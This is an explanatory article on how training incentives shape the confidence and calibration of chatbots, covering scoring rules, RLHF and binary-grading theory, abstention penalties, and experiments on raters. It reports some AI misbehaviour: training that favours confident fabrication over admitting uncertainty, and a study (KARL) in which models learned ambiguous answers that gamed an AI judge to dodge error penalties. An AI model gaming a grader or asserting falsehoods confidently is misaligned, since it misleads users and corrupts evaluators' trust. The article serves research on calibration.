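# Training incentives for confident answers and the calibration of newer language models

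## How chatbots are trained and how their confidence is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to hold a conversation and answer questions. Their fluent prose often reads the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to score probability forecasts of the weather, and researchers now use it on language models.

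Researchers still disagree about whether training itself makes chatbots overconfident, since human ratings and right-or-wrong grades can both reward guesses or answers that sound sure. They also disagree about whether newer models are better calibrated than the ones they replaced. Developers publish little evidence on either question. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks but no calibration figures. (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer this as an illustration, not a full survey, and name OpenAI's older report on GPT-4 as an exception.) The evidence therefore comes mostly from research papers, which use the word "confidence" for several different things.

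### From text prediction to assistant

Training starts with text prediction. The model works through an enormous body of text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Misplaced certainty raises the loss a lot and needless doubt also raises it, so the model gets the lowest average loss by outputting the true frequencies. Statisticians call this kind of score a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. These probabilities are about text, so they reflect facts only as far as the text does. A model at this stage is called a base model, and it may well continue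 a question with more questions instead of answering it.

Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Companies keep most of their methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its own. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fine-tuning on examples, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, an order that has become common.

In fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with good responses and apply the same next-token loss to the responses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the Olmo 3 recipe, reports that it contains about 2.1 million such examples. At this stage, the loss measures how closely the model matches the example response. If the example states a fact without hedging, the model lowers its loss by doing the same, whether or not it learned that fact in earlier training.

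Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in people's judgments. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts those choices, typically through the formula

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chatbot then writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The score predicts raters' approval, so truth affects it only to the extent that raters notice the truth and prefer it. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The Olmo 3 recipe uses this method with about 150,000 pairs.

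Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule. On a mathematics problem, the rule compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On a programming task, it can run tests. Developers rely on this stage to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In its basic form, the reward has no term for confidence. A lucky guess gets 1, while "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer, which is important to the theory of why chatbots guess.

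### Four things called confidence

Token probability is the probability that the model's own output distribution gives to the words of its answer. For an answer y to a question x, it is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Multiplying token probabilities gives very small values for long answers, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which makes long and short answers comparable. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the chosen letter. This method doesn't require asking the model how confident it is, but many providers do not release the probabilities. It also works poorly for reasoning models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, notes that the final answer's token probabilities can be close to 1 after long reasoning,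 because the uncertainty lay in the earlier reasoning steps.

Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is the number or label a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Most comparisons of current commercial models rely on it because researchers can collect it from any chatbot. Researchers ask for it in different ways, and Kumaran used both a scale from 0 to 100 and ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

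Chatbots also express confidence in words, through hedges such as "I think", "possibly" and "as far as I know". These are what ordinary users see, since few people ask a chatbot for a percentage. Hedges are hard to score because someone has to decide what probability a word like "probably" stands for.

Then there is abstention: the model can decline to answer. This gives a yes or a no where the other forms give a degree, and it depends on what a mistake costs as well as on confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, write the rule down. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. With confidence c, the expected score for answering is c − (1 − c)λ, which is at least zero when

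c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a chatbot earns one point for a correct answer and zero for abstaining. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it gets the best expected score by always answering. If a wrong answer loses 4 points, answering raises its expected score only when it is more than 80% confident. A chatbot that rarely abstains may therefore be very confident, or its training may have penalized mistakes lightly or not at all.

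All of these share a further ambiguity. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Confidence may therefore refer to the particular answer given or to the model's chance of getting the question right over many tries. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* and show that they lead to different scores. For example, a model might get a question right on 60% of its tries and state 60% confidence every time. Its stated confidence has zero error as an estimate of its own ability, but an expected squared error of 0.24 when judged against single answers, all of it from random variation between tries.

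### Scoring confidence

The usual scores need two entries for each question: a confidence p between 0 and 1, and a mark y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is perfect if, at every level of confidence p, the share of right answers is p. Overconfidence is a single signed number:

overconfidence = average p − average y

This can mislead when errors cancel, as they do for a model that is too sure on hard questions and too doubtful on easy ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against that. Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy inside each bin, and average the gaps by the size of the bins. With nₘ of the N answers in bin m,

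ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

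AUROC = P(p of a right answer > p of a wrong one) + ½ · P(the two are equal)

Brier's own measure is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score, like the loss in text prediction, is a proper scoring rule, but ECE is not. An example shows why researchers want both, along with AUROC. Three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

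| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every question | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| C | 95% on 60 questions (57 right), 32.5% on 40 (13 right) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.116 |

Model A is overconfident by 20 points. Each of its 70 right answers has a squared error of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of its 30 wrong ones has a squared error of 0.81, for an average of 0.25. Model B is perfectly calibrated but close to useless, since a user who sees "70%" on everything can't tell which answers to check. Model C is just as well calibrated, and its confidence tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Of the 70 × 30 = 2,100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,539 and the two tie in 522. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (1,539 + 261) / 2,100, or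 about 0.86.

The Brier score falls by almost half between B and C, although calibration was perfect to begin with. The reason is in the algebra. If every answer in a bin carries the same confidence, and a is overall accuracy, then

Brier = Σₘ (nₘ / N)(confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ)² + a(1 − a) − Σₘ (nₘ / N)(accuracyₘ − a)²

Only the first term measures calibration. The middle term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%, and the last, which lowers the score, grows with discrimination. A fourth model, D, gets 95 of the 100 questions right and states 100% confidence every time. Its Brier score is 0.05, the best of the four, but it is overconfident by 5 points. A model can get a lower Brier score by knowing more, so a lower score alone does not prove better calibration. This matters for any comparison of old and new models, because the new ones nearly always know more.

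The literature uses the term "calibration" loosely. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by Brier score and says that "lower values indicate better calibration". Its baseline is a model that guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence, which scores 0.1875. Model B scores worse, at 0.21, although both are perfectly calibrated and B gets nearly three times as many questions right. The paper does also report ECE and the signed gap. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) uses "calibration" to mean the ranking of outcomes, which is discrimination, though it states this choice openly.

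The main problem with ECE is that it depends on how answers are binned. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and 50% on another 50, and gets 35 right in each set. With one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so ECE is 0. With two bins, one for each confidence level, ECE is 0.20 for the same answers. Studies use finer bins, commonly 10 or 15 of equal width, and the effect can be slight. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) switched between ways of estimating calibration error, and the gap between two forms of confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027.

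### One model, several verdicts

A model's measured calibration can depend far more on which form of confidence researchers use than on how they bin it. Kumaran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 2,000 factual questions as four-option multiple choice, and it got 63.7% right. Its token probabilities looked very well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019, and had an AUROC of 0.742. The confidence it stated on a scale from 0 to 100 looked poor, with an ECE of 0.217 and an AUROC of 0.606.

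The ECE comparison favors the token probabilities because Kumaran had rescaled them but not the stated numbers. He used temperature scaling, dividing the model's raw scores by 4.1 before converting them to probabilities, and had chosen 4.1 on separate questions to make ECE small. Dividing by a number above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the choice of 4.1 shows that the raw ones were much too sharp. AUROC is the fairer comparison because rescaling leaves the ranking of answers mostly unchanged. The token probabilities still do better on AUROC, though by how much is hard to say. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, report an AUROC of 0.90 for the same model at the same temperature. They also found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

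With its reasoning mode off, Google's Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time on a harder set of ten-option questions. Those scores had an AUROC of 0.502, no better than chance. The same model's token probabilities reached 0.800, so its output distribution contained information about which answers were correct that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Older work points the other way. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude models of that time and found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than token probability, often with half the ECE. Some of the disagreement may come from rescaling, and some from the prompt, because the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang held the answers fixed for five open models on four question sets and changed only the text before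 each answer. After a bare question, token probability averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. In 8 of them, the change reversed which form of confidence had the lower ECE, by a margin too large to attribute to noise. Claims about the calibration of token probabilities are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify the prompt.

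How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. In a second step, Kumaran showed GPT-4o its own answers and let it withdraw them. It withdrew 72% when the instructions advised that it is "better to be safe than sorry", and 35% without that advice. Across eight models, stated confidence predicted these withdrawals better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Kumaran interprets stated confidence more as a sign of readiness to stand by an answer than as an estimate of truth.

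Models can also fail to act on the confidence they state. Wang and colleagues told about ten models the penalty for a wrong answer and raised it as high as 100 points, where answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence. The models almost never abstained. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% under penalties of 10 points or more, where answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence about a quarter of the time.

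## Theory: what human ratings and right-or-wrong grades reward

GPT-5-mini kept answering even when its stated confidence was far below what the penalty for mistakes called for. Training that never penalized wrong answers could produce this behavior. According to theoretical work, human ratings and right-or-wrong grades encourage different habits. Most of the argument is simple algebra about a model that maximizes its reward perfectly. Real models don't, so the algebra can identify an incentive but can't show how strongly it affects a given chatbot.

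### How training magnifies raters' preferences

The formula that links reward-model scores to raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Turned around, it gives the gap between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other:

r(A) − r(B) = ln [ P(raters prefer A) / P(raters prefer B) ]

Suppose, for illustration, that two answers are identical except that one opens with "I'm not certain, but", and that raters choose the unhedged answer 62% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the unhedged answer about 0.5 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) is about 0.62.

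The chatbot then trains against those scores, with a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, and p(y) for the probability after training. Training tries to maximize

average reward − β · D(p, p₀), where D(p, p₀) = Σ p(y) · ln [ p(y) / p₀(y) ]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate. The constant β sets the price of moving away. To find the best p, define

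p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective leaves β · ln Z − β · D(p, p*). The choice of p has no effect on Z, and a divergence can't fall below zero, so the best choice is p = p*. In other words, the optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). For two versions of an answer,

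p*(A) / p*(B) = [ p₀(A) / p₀(B) ] · exp( [r(A) − r(B)] / β )

Suppose the starting model hedges half the time and β is 0.25. The reward advantage of 0.5 then multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by e², or about 7.4, so the trained model gives the unhedged version about 88% of the time, even though only 62% of raters preferred it.

In effect, training raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, here the fourth power. The table gives the share of unhedged answers at the optimum when the starting model hedges half the time.

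| Raters' preference for the unhedged version | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 52.5% | 60% | 73% |
| 62% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 73% | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If raters instead preferred the hedged version by the same margin, 88% of the output would carry a hedge. The result also depends on how often the model hedged before training. A model that starts out hedging 90% of the time would still hedge about 55% of the time after training with raters who prefer confident wording by that margin. Overconfidence follows only if raters prefer confident wording, which needs to be tested in experiments on raters.

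If they do, the damage depends on whether the preference applies to right and wrong answers alike. Imagine a model that gets half its questions right. It leaves out the hedge on 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so an unhedged answer is right 80% of the time. Now give every unhedged answer the same reward edge of 0.5, with β still at 0.25. The unhedged share rises to 97% among right answers and 65% among wrong ones, and an unhedged answer is now right only 60% of the time. The model has lost no knowledge, but its plain assertions have become much less reliable. (Its rare hedges tell the reader more than before: 91% of hedged answers are now wrong, up from 80%.)

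### Raters who seldom check

Raters could discourage false claims by marking them down. But checking claims takes time, and an exact answer looks more useful than a vague one to a rater who doesn't check.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a question asks for a date, and one answer gives an exact day while the other gives only the season. The exact day is wrong 60% of the time, and the rater checks one answer in five. An exact date always loses if the rater finds that it is wrong, and otherwise wins 65% of its comparisons. The rater catches 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the exact dates, so they win 0.88 × 0.65, or about 57%, of all comparisons. If the model initially gave each answer half the time, training at β = 0.25 would raise the exact date's share to 76%.

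If raters check this rarely, even an exact date that was always wrong would win 52% of the time. Raters would have to check about 38% of answers for the vague answer to do as well as the date that is wrong 60% of the time. This result depends heavily on the assumed 65% win rate for unchecked dates. If that rate were only 55%, the date that is wrong 60% of the time would win 48% overall, and training would favor the vague answer.

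DeVilling (2025) takes the argument much further in a philosophical essay, *The Polite Liar*, where he claims that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of RLHF. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. He argues that human preference signals consist of fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth", so a model learns to seem reliable whatever the evidence. He assumes that raters mark down admissions of uncertainty and that users rate a model lower when it abstains.

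Truth has some influence on ratings unless raters never check, so the claim that it has none is stronger than the algebra supports. In the example of the date, an answer that was always right would win 65% of comparisons and one that was always wrong would win 52%, a much smaller difference than a user would want. DeVilling's cases don't isolate the effect of ratings either. He describes a chatbot that gave the time in Tokyo without access to a clock, and a coding assistant that wrote code for a library that doesn't exist, but a model trained only to predict text can also invent such things. He also cites a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' answers but nobody separately assessed their accuracy. Those evaluators resemble the rater who seldom checks, although they weren't supplying training data.

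DeVilling is more convincing on the difference between a model's confidence numbers and its wording. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If every answer reads "The answer is X", readers get no warning about the 15 wrong ones. Human ratings could therefore make a chatbot's wording overconfident without changing its calibration scores.

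*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the argument more carefully, concluding that training moves the chatbot toward detailed fabrication if the reward model favors length and confidence over accuracy. The derivation supports this conditional claim, but whether the reward model does favor them has to be measured.

### Why a binary grade rewards guessing

The argument about right-or-wrong grades doesn't assume anything about what people like. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made it in a September 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and *Nature* published a later version in April 2026. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, was at Georgia Tech. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood.

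The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines a binary grader as one that gives every response either 1 or 0 and gives 0 to every abstention. Even if a test-taker has no idea which response earns the point, at least one must have some chance of earning it, while an abstention has none. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, whatever the test-taker believes. OpenAI's 2025 blog post of the same name uses a stranger's birthday as its example. A guess of September 10 has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

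Suppose a leaderboard gives one point for each correct answer, and two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses on all of them and gets four right. The guessing model scores 64 points and the abstaining model 60, even though the guessing model gave 36 false answers and the abstaining model gave none.

The theorem is about the best possible choice, but the pressure toward that choice can be much stronger for some guesses than for others. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p, compared with zero for an abstention. If training includes the drift penalty, and the model can't tell which of its guesses are right, the odds of guessing rise by a factor of exp(p/β). With β at 0.25, that factor is 7.4 for a guess with an even chance of being right, but only 1.01 for the birthday guess.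 Training of this kind would mostly encourage guesses that have a fair chance of being right. Without the drift penalty, the optimum is to guess every time.

Kalai and colleagues then examined how ten benchmarks from prominent mid-2025 leaderboards treat abstention. The ten included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, "I don't know" might still score lower (3 or 4 points, as an unhelpful response) than a fair response with factual errors (5 or 6).

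Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their prominence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience and FACTS as newer benchmarks whose scoring accounts for abstention. It also lists several training methods that reward abstention, but notes that those methods are still evaluated with binary scoring.

### Where the wrong answers come from

Binary grading gives a model a reason to guess, but the preprint traces the supply of false answers to an earlier stage, text prediction. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that the training text contains no errors at all. They then use the base model as a classifier: any statement to which it gives a probability above a set threshold counts as valid, and any other statement counts as false. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

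error rate of the base model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (number of valid statements / number of false ones) − δ

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that ordinary text-prediction training keeps δ, the measure of miscalibration, small. The ratio of valid to wrong answers is also small for a question such as someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. A base model that can't tell true statements of some kind from false ones will therefore generate false ones.

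Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one at a time. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The calculation uses Alan Turing's estimator. The share of a sample made up of items that occur once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The facts seen once are therefore used to estimate how many facts the model never saw. For a person whose birthday never appeared, a calibrated model spreads its probability over the calendar, so whichever date it picks is almost certainly wrong.

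The model gives that date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is accurate, but the sentence containing it reads as confidently as any other. A model can therefore be well calibrated in this sense and still produce many confident falsehoods. A base model could avoid them by writing "I don't know" more often than its training text does, but its loss would go up. The theorem also uses a weak form of calibration, which compares the model with the training text at a single probability threshold, so a small δ doesn't guarantee a low ECE.

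This does not make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. In a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) called the work "entirely theoretical" and said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucinations.

### Putting a price on errors

The remedy proposed in the preprint is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in advance. The instructions give a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the earlier rule for abstention with λ set to t/(1 − t), so answering scores better on average than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 75% the average is 0, and at 60% it is −0.6. The preprint misprints this penalty as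 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of about 67%.

In the imaginary contest above, a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer leaves the cautious model with 60 points and lowers the guessing model's score to 64 − 108 = −44.

Some exams for people have long stated the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. Kalai and colleagues cite India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also scored language models with penalties before, but usually without mentioning them in the prompt. That omission makes rankings arbitrary, because cautious models rank higher when the hidden penalty is larger. If the instructions state a confidence threshold, one model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds it. Kalai and colleagues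 call this behavioral calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

The *Nature* version adds a proposal for "open-rubric" evaluation, in which the test question includes the grading rule. As *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* words the rule, the model should abstain if its probability of being correct is below t, and an abstention earns the credit that an answer with probability t of being correct would earn on average. At t = 0.75, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. In the ordinary case, the rule is that the model should never abstain and should make its best guess.

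Partial credit and penalties create the same incentive. Subtracting t from the open-rubric scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), the scores in the preprint. In practice, open-rubric scores stay between 0 and 1 at every threshold, while under the penalty version one mistake at t = 0.99 subtracts 99 points and can outweigh the rest of a test.

The choice of scale matters if a test varies the threshold from question to question. Suppose t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a model answers whenever its confidence c is above t. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average open-rubric score on a question is

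c · y + (1 − c²) / 2 = ½ + ½ · [ y − (c − y)² ]

The squared term is the Brier score. Over a test, the average is ½ + ½ (accuracy − Brier score), so the model is graded on the accuracy of its confidence even though it never states that confidence as a number.

Models A, B and C in the earlier table each got 70 out of 100 questions right, so they have the same accuracy, although only C's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If they acted on their stated confidence, they would score 0.725, 0.745 and 0.792 respectively on an open-rubric test with random thresholds.

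### What each signal changes, and what it ignores

If overconfidence comes from human ratings, it should show up in the features of an answer that raters notice, mainly its tone and level of detail. Hedges should become rarer in both right and wrong answers, and exact dates should replace vague ones. An automatic grader usually just compares the final answer with a key, so "I think it's 42" and "It's 42" get the same score, and the grade doesn't discourage hedging. Right-or-wrong grades should instead affect *whether* the model answers, with the largest change on questions where a guess has a reasonable chance of being right.

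Grades can also distort token probabilities even when they don't reward a confident tone. Suppose a model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and those figures are accurate. If it picks answers at those rates, it will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer toward 100%, while that answer's chance of being right stays at 60%. Unlike expected accuracy, the loss in text prediction is a proper scoring rule, so it would rise sharply under such a change.

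With the drift penalty at β = 0.25, the 60% rises only to about 77%. In two-way choices like this one, a likelier answer before training is still likelier afterward, so discrimination can survive while calibration gets worse. Likewise, in Kumaran's experiment, GPT-4o's raw token probabilities were much too sharp but still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Human ratings could also produce this pattern, since raters too reward the answer they believe is right.

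Human ratings and right-or-wrong grades don't normally score the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is. If the model states a confidence number with every answer and the reward doesn't depend on that number, then exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimum is the same for every number that could accompany a given answer. The numbers therefore keep their starting probabilities for that answer, but accuracy can still change. If a model states 80% on average and training raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%, its overconfidence falls from 30 points to 10 with no change in its average stated confidence.

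In real training, the same network produces both the answer and the stated confidence, so an update meant for one can shift the other. A rater may also reward "I'm 95% sure" as confident wording. The theory doesn't predict which way stated confidence will move, but it does imply that neither human ratings nor right-or-wrong grades will correct it if it becomes inaccurate. Correcting it requires a reward that scores the stated confidence itself, which some researchers have since tried.

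### Objections and replies

Benchmarks are not the training reward, and testing a model after training can't change it. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It argues instead that leaderboards that count only accuracy motivate developers to build models that guess. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how companies behave, which the theorem can't establish.

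A better reply is that training often uses the same grading. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard binary reward for short factual questions as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. The theorem applies directly wherever developers train with that reward. It is hard to say how much of a commercial chatbot's training works this way, because companies publish so little about it.

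The same work suggests that payoffs alone don't reliably predict a model's behavior. Its alternative reward gives 1 point for a right answer and also 1 point for admitting uncertainty, so a model that perfectly maximized it would never answer. But after training with this reward, the open model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of one set of questions and 27.5% of another.

Users may also not want a chatbot that abstains. If DeVilling is right about them, a company that fixed its grading would still have raters who favor answers over abstentions. Stated thresholds partly address this because they can vary by use. Someone looking for ideas can ask for a best guess, while someone checking a drug dose can ask for near certainty. But hardly anyone states a threshold, so the developer has to choose a default. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty for a mistake should ideally reflect the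 harm it does, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They settle for thresholds that are explicit even if somewhat arbitrary. These make the grading fair but don't show how often a company's customers will accept "I don't know".

Penalties also work only if a model can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, cautions that the rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate. Suppose a model is 85% confident on a group of questions and gets 65% of them right. At a threshold of 75%, it answers them all and loses an average of 0.4 points a question, although its confidence implies a gain of 0.4. If its confidence didn't distinguish at all between questions it gets right and those it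 gets wrong, the best it could do would be to answer everything or nothing.

OpenAI replies that it can be easier for a model to recognize that it can't answer a question than to answer it correctly. A small model that can't read Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that can read a little has to work out how sure it is. This argument applies better to ignorance of a whole subject than to a single missing fact, such as a birthday that isn't in the training text. Penalties during training could also teach a model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, if those questions share recognizable features.

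Some evidence suggests that the necessary signal exists. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and modeled its choices as a function of its confidence, controlling for question difficulty. They also tested rival explanations, such as the question's topic and how accessible the relevant knowledge was. They conclude that confidence drives the decision to abstain.

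A model may have an internal signal of its uncertainty and still not use it when the prompt states a confidence threshold. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the models' stated confidence stayed flat as the announced penalty for errors rose, so they had not lost track of their uncertainty. But they kept answering, and their average scores on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam fell below the zero they would have earned by always abstaining. This is evidence that adding a sentence to the prompt is not enough. It doesn't refute Kalai and colleagues, who argue that developers would build different models if the main leaderboards used such rules. The models may have kept answering because their training never penalized mistakes, but the results would look the same if they were simply unable to apply the rule.

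Open-rubric tests have their own problems. A model that abstains on every question earns a score equal to the threshold t, so it gets 75% when the threshold is 75%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* shows that a model beats this score exactly when its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold. It recommends reporting results across a range of thresholds, which would show how heavily errors must be penalized before each model is no longer worth consulting. It also points out that answer keys contain mistakes. A model that rightly abstains on a faulty question scores lower than one that happens to give the key's wrong answer, and no scoring rule can fix that.

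Someone also has to decide what counts as an abstention. The *Nature* paper treats the possible outcomes as right, wrong or "I don't know", a scheme the preprint calls a "false trichotomy" because it ignores partial answers and degrees of error. Models can also exploit the boundary between answering and abstaining. *KARL* (2026) reports that when a language model alone sorted responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, training encouraged ambiguous responses. The judge could classify these as correct if they happened to contain the answer and as uncertain if they didn't, so they escaped the penalty for errors. The researchers dealt with this by searching for fixed phrases such as "I don't know" before the judge classified anything. That works for short factual questions, but it gives no credit for hedges phrased any other way.

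Finally, models make some confident errors even when they know the relevant facts. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% for eight setups of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. In many cases, the model that erred answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from the training text that override the decisive detail. Because the test forced a choice, it can't show whether the models would have abstained if they could. But a model that is sure of a mistaken inference would answer whatever confidence threshold was set, so a penalty for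 wrong answers at test time would lower its score without making it abstain.

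## Experiments on raters and reward models

The theory leaves open whether raters prefer confident wording and how often they catch false claims. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested both with crowdworkers in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

### What raters notice and what they miss

The crowdworkers read responses to three kinds of request: summarize a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. One group marked each response for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group scored its quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the quality score from the error marks. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it too, but by much less. Truth therefore does enter human ratings, contrary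 to DeVilling's claim, though raters punish a false answer less than a refusal to answer. (A refusal here means something like "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that", which may annoy people more than an honest "I don't know".)

The regression relies on error marks that also came from crowdworkers, and those marks were not always independent of their general impressions. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers marked these responses as less factual, even though the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the request.

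In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to change the tone of the responses. They told the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". With two other instructions, they asked for very simple or very complex language. They checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

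| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

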